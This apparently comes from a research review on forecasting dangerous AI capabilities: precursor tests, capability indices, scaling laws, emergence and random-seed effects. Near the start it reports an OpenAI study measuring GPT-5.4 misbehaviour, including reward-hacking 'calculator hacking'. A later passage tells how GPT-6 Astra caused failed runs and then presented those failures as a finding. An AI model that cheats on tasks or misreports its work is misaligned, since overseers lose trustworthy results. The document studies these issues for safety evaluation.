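OpenAI ran a stricter check, on propensity instead of capability. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways after release, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation correctly predicted whether rates of misbehavior would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. These percentages include earlier models and count only the types of misbehavior that both methods covered and whose rates changed by at least half.

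But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which the researchers predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Comparing the forecasts with that simple baseline showed that the method added little for behaviors that stayed about the same. A future test of precursors could use the same design, with forecasts fixed in advance and a general capability index as the baseline.

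## General capability and training scale as rival predictors

A general capability index is a hard baseline to beat because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others. A precursor score may correlate strongly with a target capability only because both rise with overall ability. If a developer already knows a model's index score or training compute, the precursor score is useful only if it makes predictions of the target capability more accurate.

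### What a precursor has to add

Suppose a planning test has a correlation of 0.80 with success at a dangerous task. A general capability index has a correlation of 0.85 with the dangerous task and 0.90 with the planning test. (All three numbers are invented.) The *partial correlation* measures how much of the link between the planning test and the dangerous task remains after allowing for the index:

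(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) ÷ √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)) = 0.15

The index alone accounts for 72% of the variation in success at the dangerous task, and adding the planning test raises this only to 73%. Considerable overlap between the index and the planning test is realistic, since general ability accounted for about two thirds of the variation in Apollo Research's precursor scores.

Even that extra percentage point could be due to chance. When researchers fit a straight-line formula to a set of models, adding a variable never makes the fit worse, even if the variable is random noise. They therefore need to test the precursor on new models. They fit one formula that uses only the index and another that uses both the index and the precursor, then use each formula to predict the target scores of models left out of the fitting, preferably later and stronger ones. The precursor's *added predictive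 value* is how much it reduces the prediction error, as in this invented example.

| New model | Actual target score | Predicted from the index | Predicted from the index and the precursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 26% | 23% |
| B | 35% | 33% | 34% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| D | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| Average error | | 6 points | 3.5 points |

Here the precursor cuts the average error by 42%. Evaluators who want early warning should also check the underestimates separately, because those lead to missed warnings. The index alone underestimated model C by 10 points, and adding the precursor corrected less than half of that.

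### Predicting agents from ordinary benchmarks

Researchers usually study the effect of scale by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead compares 77 existing public models from 21 families, using their scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

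They first used principal component analysis to look for a few common factors behind the scores. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

The researchers then mapped these factors to the score they wanted to predict, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In its simplest form, the formula is

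predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + c

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the model's scores on the three factors, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant c to fit the known results. If x rises from −4 to −2, the predicted score rises from 2% to 12%. If x rises from −2 to 0, the predicted score rises from 12% to 50%. The same improvement in ability therefore raises the predicted score much more in the middle of the curve than near the bottom.

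Within each model family, the general factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But some families gained more ability from the same compute than others, so training compute was a poor basis for comparing models from different developers. The common factors gave better predictions.

The test most relevant to dangerous capabilities used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks for agents. Ruan and colleagues set aside the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted their formula to the rest. The formula accurately predicted the scores of the models set aside, although the models used for fitting scored more than 10 points lower. This result is encouraging, but it includes only three predictions.

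A specific skill can add predictive information to a general ability score. HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in the fitted formulas for both agent benchmarks, and using three factors gave the best predictions in most of the study's experiments. However, the skill was measured with an ordinary benchmark, not a specially designed precursor test.

Ruan and colleagues guarded against hindsight by publishing their formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same results as the full set of 47. Using fewer models would help in studying dangerous capabilities, because evaluators cannot afford to run an expensive test on dozens of them. They still need some models that score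 above chance on that test.

### Forecasts with dates attached

To plan safeguards, a developer needs to know when models will reach a given capability level, as well as which models are stronger. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of the best available models. Each method started from either release date or training compute. Two predicted the scores directly from that input, while the other four first predicted general ability and used it to predict the scores.

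The two measures of general ability were the main common factor from Ruan's method and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model's rating rises when people prefer its answers, and rises more when the other model has a high rating.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

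| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Adding the common factor to the release date cut the error by about a third. Adding Elo to training compute made the predictions much worse, so an extra step does not always help. None of the six methods used a specific precursor skill, but a researcher could add one to the best method and see whether the error falls below 8.2 points.

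Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on the agent benchmarks Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. SWE-bench Verified is a version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench whose problems people have checked. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 equals the expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Higher level | Expected date for the higher level | 95% interval |
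|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, limited elicitation | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Progress on Cybench was faster than forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every challenge it attempted on all ten tries. Models passed 90% at least eight months before the expected date, at the start of the 95% interval. An S-shaped curve through the forecasts for January and December gives about 75% for April, which is 25 points too low, compared with the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest.

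Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, so the full benchmark might have produced a lower score. But even if Mythos Preview had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, well above the forecast.

The backtest probably made the method look more reliable than it was, because some of its test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that this gave them little evidence about longer forecasts. They also warned that their predictions might be too cautious, because most of their data came from models that had improved through more pretraining, while developers were starting to train models to reason at length before answering. The predictions did turn out to be too cautious, although their intervals left much more room for late arrivals than for early ones.

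Either step of the method could have caused the mistake, because general ability may have risen faster than predicted from the dates, or hacking scores may have risen faster than general ability. Mythos Preview was also above the trend on Anthropic's own general index, so the dates were probably at least part of the problem. If so, a developer could have made a better prediction by measuring the model's general ability than by using the calendar, but only after the model existed.

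Elicitation made an even larger difference to the forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. Forecasts based on the simple set-up predicted that models would reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years later than forecasts that included the strongest results. A developer who scheduled safeguards by the later date would have been planning for weakly elicited models.

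### How far training scale can predict

Developers choose a model's training compute before training starts, so a reliable prediction from compute would give the earliest warning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can perform after fine-tuning. It fits a curve to results from thousands of open models so that 98% of scores should fall below it.

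On four of six benchmarks, the share of models from the next few months that also stayed below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, more of the new models exceeded the curve than expected, because fine-tuning kept raising scores for the same amount of pretraining. A limit on training compute could therefore become too lenient for mathematics while remaining reasonable for tests of knowledge.

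Compute added predictive value. Across all six benchmarks, the curve based on compute misestimated the share of models below it by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. But the comparison covered only the range of compute where old and new models overlapped. This tests whether the curve holds for later models of similar size, but a developer planning the largest model yet needs to know whether it holds beyond that range.

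Scores on particular tasks often do not follow pretraining loss, another measure of training progress. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close straight-line relationship between the task score and a simple transformation of the loss in only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

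The relationship also depended on choices that seem minor. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but showed one in a study with a wider range. An evaluator who compares only a few similar models could therefore wrongly conclude that a skill does not improve with scale.

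Some tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable, because Lourie and colleagues count a sudden rise as irregular even if it follows a sigmoid, and Ruan's method uses sigmoids. Many of the models were also small, with no more than a billion parameters in one of the two studies the paper drew on. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a smooth loss curve implies smooth progress on a particular dangerous task. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could predict average scores across many tasks but not scores on individual ones.

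### A predictor that learns from past training runs

A more flexible method can handle some of these irregular tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, using 144 past training runs and 66 tasks, to predict how a language model's scores will change during the rest of its training. For a new run, the network estimates the scores for the last 80% of training from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of a sample text.

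The new method's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard sigmoid based on average loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true later losses, which nobody would know in advance. The new method also worked on models much larger than those in its training data and on tasks absent from that data, as long as it was given early scores on those tasks.

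The researchers then removed parts of the input to see what each contributed, which comes close to the test of added value described above. A version given only the earlier task scores achieved about 90% of the improvement over the sigmoid, and the detailed probabilities supplied the other 10%. Adding average probabilities, which reflect the model's general progress, to the task scores made predictions less accurate on eight of ten groups of tasks.

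A task's earlier scores therefore predicted its later scores much better than a general measure of training progress did. This supports testing easier versions of a dangerous task, because earlier scores are of little use for prediction if they are all zero. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and they predicted later stages of a training run already under way. Forecasting next year's model is harder, since its developer may change the training method.

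### Using a capability index as an alarm

In April 2026, Anthropic began using a general capability index as a warning sign that AI is speeding up AI research. It had previously used models' failures at a set of research tasks to argue that the models could not yet greatly accelerate research. By the time of Mythos Preview, recent models passed nearly all of these tasks, so the results no longer supported that argument.

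The index adapts a method from Epoch AI and combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. A statistical model places each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so Anthropic can compare models that were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

The company looks for acceleration by plotting the scores of its best models against time. It fits one straight line to an earlier period and another to a recent one, then divides the recent slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast. If there is no acceleration, AI is probably not speeding up the company's progress, but staff need to find the cause of any acceleration they see.

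For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the recent period. That range is wide for a warning signal. At these rates, the 14-point gap that lasted 12 months in the earlier example would last between 2.8 and 6.5 months.

To guard against a false alarm, Anthropic recalculated the index as it would have appeared at each earlier release and checked whether every new model looked like a break in the trend. It also repeated the calculation without certain groups of benchmarks and models. An upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. The index had few benchmarks difficult enough for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Only the company's best models counted towards the trend, so each one strongly affected the slope.

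Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which staff attributed the gains to human research done without much help from AI. It also surveyed technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. When the company investigated early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind.

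These explanations are plausible, but outsiders could not check the most important one because Anthropic withheld details of the research advances, although it gave external reviewers more information. An index can show that progress has accelerated without showing why, so the decision still depended on Anthropic's interpretation.

The index also lags. As Anthropic pointed out, a new model's score reflects any help earlier models gave in building it. The new model's own effect on research shows up only in its successors' scores. Seven months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The bend in April may have been an early sign of this, or it may have come from unrelated human discoveries, as the company believed at the time.

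### When an index hides a difference

A high score on a general index does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI checks this with tasks from its own employees' work, graded by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scoring 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

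Their successors also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

Average scores on these tasks are uncertain because the test is small. The October round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so an unusually good or bad result on one or two tasks can move the average by several points. Small differences on the index should also be read with caution. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points higher than Lee does, which is as large as the gap between the two models Lee compares.

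Models with similar index scores can also have different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a separate index for mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first overall on their benchmark of 11 professional and technical fields but did poorly at software engineering. An overall score can hide a weakness like this, and it could equally hide an unusual strength at hacking.

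The work tasks also test skills that most benchmarks measure badly. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgment. A precursor test of whether an agent notices its own mistakes might therefore improve predictions for long, open-ended tasks, even after controlling for the index.

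An index for one field is a possible compromise between a general index and a single precursor. Epoch AI also compares models on cybersecurity alone. Mantell and Stewart report that, by this measure, the best open-weight model in October 2026 roughly matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. A cybersecurity index is also a stricter baseline than a general index for judging a proposed precursor of cyberattacks. If a planning test improves predictions of which models can take over a simulated network, even after accounting for their cybersecurity scores, evaluators have good reason to keep using the test.

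## Emergence and sharp transitions

Evaluators can use a capability index or a precursor score to predict a dangerous ability only if there is a trend to extend. Some abilities show no trend at first. Models do no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improve quickly, a pattern researchers call *emergence*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating the scores of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

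Three-digit addition is a standard example of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have predicted about 32% for the largest model. But the comparison includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose suddenly or steadily between those sizes.

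### Jumps across sizes, during training and from new methods

Wei's definition concerns jumps in performance between model sizes, which undermine forecasts from smaller models. One of Wei's examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested. The earlier failure was therefore weak evidence that the approach could not work, even though GPT-3 was the largest model available.

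An ability can also appear suddenly during a single training run, which makes tests of the half-trained model less reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C A B", a model should predict C, because C followed B the first time. In one set of models, this ability formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. METR's template requires a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. For a model of fixed size, going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens only about doubles the compute, so the whole change could fall between two tests.

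*Grokking* is a more extreme case. A small network trained on arithmetic problems soon memorises them but stays near chance on new ones for a long time before improving sharply. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have not shown that the numerical findings from grokking experiments carry over to pretraining large language models.

A new prompt, tool or training method can cause a jump in the capabilities of a model that evaluators have already tested. Bengio and colleagues give the example that models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Better tools had a similar effect on GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, so such jumps are probably becoming more important.

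Some techniques help only above a certain model size. In Wei's examples, step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. One method of fine-tuning models to follow instructions worsened performance in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it in those with around 100 billion. An evaluator who tests a technique only on a small model may therefore wrongly dismiss it. But these sizes are not fixed, as other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work in smaller models with a different design.

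| Where the jump occurs | Warning that can fail | What evaluators can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Across model sizes | Forecast from smaller models | Test the larger model during and after training |
| During one training run | Test of an earlier version from the same run | Test more often, and test the finished model |
| After a change of prompt, tools or training method | Earlier test of the same model | Retest when methods improve, and leave a safety margin |

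### The objection about all-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps in performance across model sizes come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An *exact-match* test gives credit only if every token is right, so the model succeeds with probability p^L. Long tasks are much harder than short ones for the same reason. The table shows the effect for a 20-token answer.

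| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score | Chance of no correct answers in a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 31% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | Under 0.01% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 46. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

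Small tests make a jump in capability look sharper. A model with 70% accuracy per token gets a 20-token answer entirely right about once in 1,250 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 such questions. The evaluator then cannot distinguish it from a model with no ability at the task.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem because a model gets credit only when it assigns the right option the highest probability. That probability can rise for a long time without changing the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that an underlying ability can improve steadily with the logarithm of model size and still appear to jump if a benchmark reports only whether the ability has passed a threshold.

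Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped for the longer answers, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

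They also examined jumps that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they created artificial jumps in image models, where none had been known, for example by giving credit for a reconstructed image only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

In an article from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps "put that particular concern about AI to bed", meaning the worry about unpredictable new abilities. The paper is more cautious, saying that some previously reported jumps appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

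Berti and colleagues make several fair criticisms of the evidence. One is that a measure can improve smoothly without reflecting useful skill at arithmetic. For example, the correct answer to 4,237 + 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has made only one token error by Schaeffer's measure, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer's graphs of the larger tests use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

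### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where even a continuous measure did not show gradual progress, so scoring does not explain every jump. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks during training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 11%.

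Two of those four benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Du and colleagues rescored both with continuous measures, and the probability the models gave the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the same level.

They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' scores improved before the loss reached 2.2 but were still no better than 0.75. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

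This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every jump, but it covers only the two exams, because Du and colleagues did not rescore the two mathematics benchmarks with continuous measures. The jump on the exams may also partly reflect learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, identify this as the cause of the jumps on MMLU. If so, evaluators might have found the models' knowledge earlier by asking the questions in another format.

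A developer also cannot use a loss of 2.2 as a general alarm level. Loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens, so figures from two companies are not directly comparable. Nor does anyone know the loss at which a jump happens until someone has observed the jump.

Later evidence on sharp transitions is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues that mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the text, even when the researchers measured it by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures taken inside small models. But Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks they analysed, using results from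 thousands of public models.

Sun and Wang's findings are compatible with jumps in individual models. Their curves average over many models with different designs and training data, and if each model jumps at a different size, the average will be smooth. Such an average is useful for describing the field, but a developer needs to know about a particular model.

### What to measure when only complete success is dangerous

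For some dangerous tasks, only complete success matters. An attacker gains little from a program that fails to take over a computer because one instruction is wrong. If an attack required 20 correct tokens, the danger would follow the exact-match column in the table, so the jump in danger would be real even though the underlying skill improved steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's objection is about predictability and does not rule out all-or-nothing measures.

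Evaluators therefore need an all-or-nothing score to judge present danger and a continuous score to forecast future danger. Suppose the error rate per token halves every year, from 40% to 20% and then 10%. The exact-match score for a 20-token answer rises from practically zero to 1% and then 12%. In the second year, an evaluator who tracks the error rate per token could project that it will fall to 3.4% in about two and a half years, when the model will get half its answers completely right. An evaluator who tracks only exact matches would have two scores near zero, which provide almost no basis for a projection.

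Real tasks rarely follow such a simple pattern. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. The loss improved even in small models whose scores were close to chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Lourie and colleagues likewise found no simple relationship between loss and scores on most of the tasks they examined. A continuous measure can show that performance is improving without showing how much more it must improve before the model succeeds.

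The best continuous measures probably track parts of the task that an attacker needs to complete. On UK AISI's simulated company network, for example, counting completed steps showed progress that a pass-or-fail score did not. A measure of how closely a model's commands resembled an expert's would also have been continuous, but a command that looks almost right may do nothing.

Larger tests also help when evaluators have to use an all-or-nothing score. They would need about 3,750 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the model with 70% accuracy per token succeed at least once. This is feasible for short questions that a program can mark, but too expensive for an attack that takes many hours to run.

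### Luck in training

A model's abilities also depend partly on its *random seed*, a number that sets the network's initial weights and often the order of its training examples. Most studies of model size train only one model at each size, so they cannot show whether another seed would have given a different result. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, using examples up to length 35, and then tested them on length 40.

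At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that failed. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common result, which a researcher who trains a single model will probably get, jumped from failure to success. On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that progress across sizes looked smooth for some seeds and sudden for others.

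The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Successful models did appear suddenly at a certain minimum size, but most models did not succeed until they were considerably larger. A researcher with only one model at each size would have overestimated how large a model had to be to learn the skill.

Repeating this experiment with large language models would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced their final layers with random weights, using 80 different seeds. They then trained the resulting versions further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The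 1.5-billion-parameter versions all scored around 25% or higher.

The 80 models' training losses did not split into two groups, so a developer watching the loss might not have noticed that some models had failed to learn the format. But answering in the right format is a simple skill, and a partly rebuilt model may behave differently from one trained from scratch. The experiment gives reason to suspect that luck plays a similar role in larger models, but it does not show how common this is.

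### Restoring an ability before it appears

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They tested Pythia, a family of public models with many saved versions from each training run, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

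Some of the smaller models never learned this task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. The probability a model assigned to the correct number stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. Since probability is continuous, exact-match scoring cannot explain this jump.

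The researchers then looked for the cause in the network's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. A network has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. When the ability appeared, one head had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the number the network needed to copy. Before that, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

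To test whether these patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved version without the ability and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 heads with those from the first version that had it, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the later model's performance, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready. They found similar results on other tasks, such as identifying which person a sentence refers to.

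This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the ability appeared. But it does not provide an early warning, because they needed a later version of the model to supply the patterns and produced the ability only one saved version early. For most of training, saved versions were 1,000 steps apart, or about 0.7% of the 143,000-step run.

The result does suggest that a small change to a network can produce an ability when most of what the ability requires is already in place. In a separate experiment with an artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues built the correct attention pattern into a network, which then learned the task almost immediately. A developer that finds a better architecture could therefore make an ability appear much earlier than expected from previous models.

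### What one small model can show

If a developer trains one small model and finds no sign of a dangerous ability, the result may be due to chance. Suppose 20% of training runs at the small size produce the ability and 90% of runs at the large size do. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of finding the ability missing in the small model and present in the large one. This would look like a sudden jump even if the share of runs that produce the ability rose gradually at the sizes in between.

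Training several small models makes a miss less likely. The table shows the chance that at least one of them has the ability, assuming the runs are independent.

| Small models trained | If 5% of runs succeed | If 20% of runs succeed | If 50% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |

One success among small models is more informative than one failure, because it shows that models of that size can learn the ability. In these experiments, larger models learned more reliably. A developer should therefore base its alarm on its best small model instead of the average, which would hide the warning if only one model in ten had succeeded.

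Chance variation between training runs also limits what a test of a full-size model can show. Even if a developer finds no dangerous ability in its newest model, a second run of the same size might produce a model that has one. Few developers could afford to repeat their largest runs to check.

Seeds may matter less for many abilities than these experiments suggest. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different runs, although a few runs differ substantially. If so, one small model will usually be a fair guide. But developers rely on early warning partly to catch unusual cases, and they cannot tell from a single run whether that run is unusual.

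### What researchers still disagree about

Bengio and colleagues write in their February 2026 report that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. They add that researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast. Their example of a jump is the improvement in addition from step-by-step prompting. Schaeffer's objection about scoring does not settle this case, because it concerns changes with model size.

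Barez and colleagues conclude more firmly that the choice of scoring measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. The evidence from Du, Zhao and Baherwani supports this. However, it comes mostly from exams, arithmetic and repeated sequences, in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it does not show how often dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

Researchers also disagree about what "emergence" means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a sudden rise in a benchmark score is not enough to establish it. In physics and biology, the term means that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description can predict its behavior, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking every molecule. Researchers would have to find such a reorganization inside a language model's network, and it need not be sudden.

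A developer that wants a warning cares more about whether a capability improves suddenly than about whether it is called emergent. Even when the improvement is sudden, looking inside the network may help, because the parts behind it can develop gradually. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many attention heads slowly became better at continuing repeated sequences, and their combined effect sharply changed the model's performance.

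## Predicting an ability before any model shows it

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model still scores at chance. If the best models all get 25% on a four-option test, extending the trend predicts 25% for every future model. Methods that predict scores from general ability or training compute also fail here, because researchers need some scores above chance to fit their curves. Snell, Wallace and colleagues wrote in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that nobody had a method for predicting whether or when an ability would appear in this situation.

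Some researchers have proposed training weak models on the task itself so that the ability appears earlier. Others look inside a network during training for the parts that the ability will need.

### How fine-tuning brings an ability forward

Snell and colleagues describe a model's score on a task with a hinge-shaped curve:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E is the loss below which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises as loss falls further. If B is 25%, E is 1.8 and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss, then models with losses of 2.5 and 1.9 both score 25%, while a model with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%. The forecaster has to estimate E using only models that score no better than guessing.

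The researchers studied saved versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly, so versions saved during one training run could stand in for a series of separately trained models.

The researchers first gave each model a *few-shot* prompt, which contains a few worked examples and involves no training. Weaker versions scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the same versions on each task. The curve kept its hinge shape, but the hinge moved to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed. More fine-tuning examples moved the hinge further.

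Snell and colleagues do not know why this happens. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the network, or it may bring out an ability that is already partly there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports the second explanation, citing evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. That explanation also fits the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that a network can be almost ready for an ability it does not yet show. If it is right, the method may give no warning of an ability whose parts have not begun to form in the weaker models.

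### From fine-tuned models back to ordinary ones

The researchers fitted a formula, which they call an *emergence law*, to the position of the hinge:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

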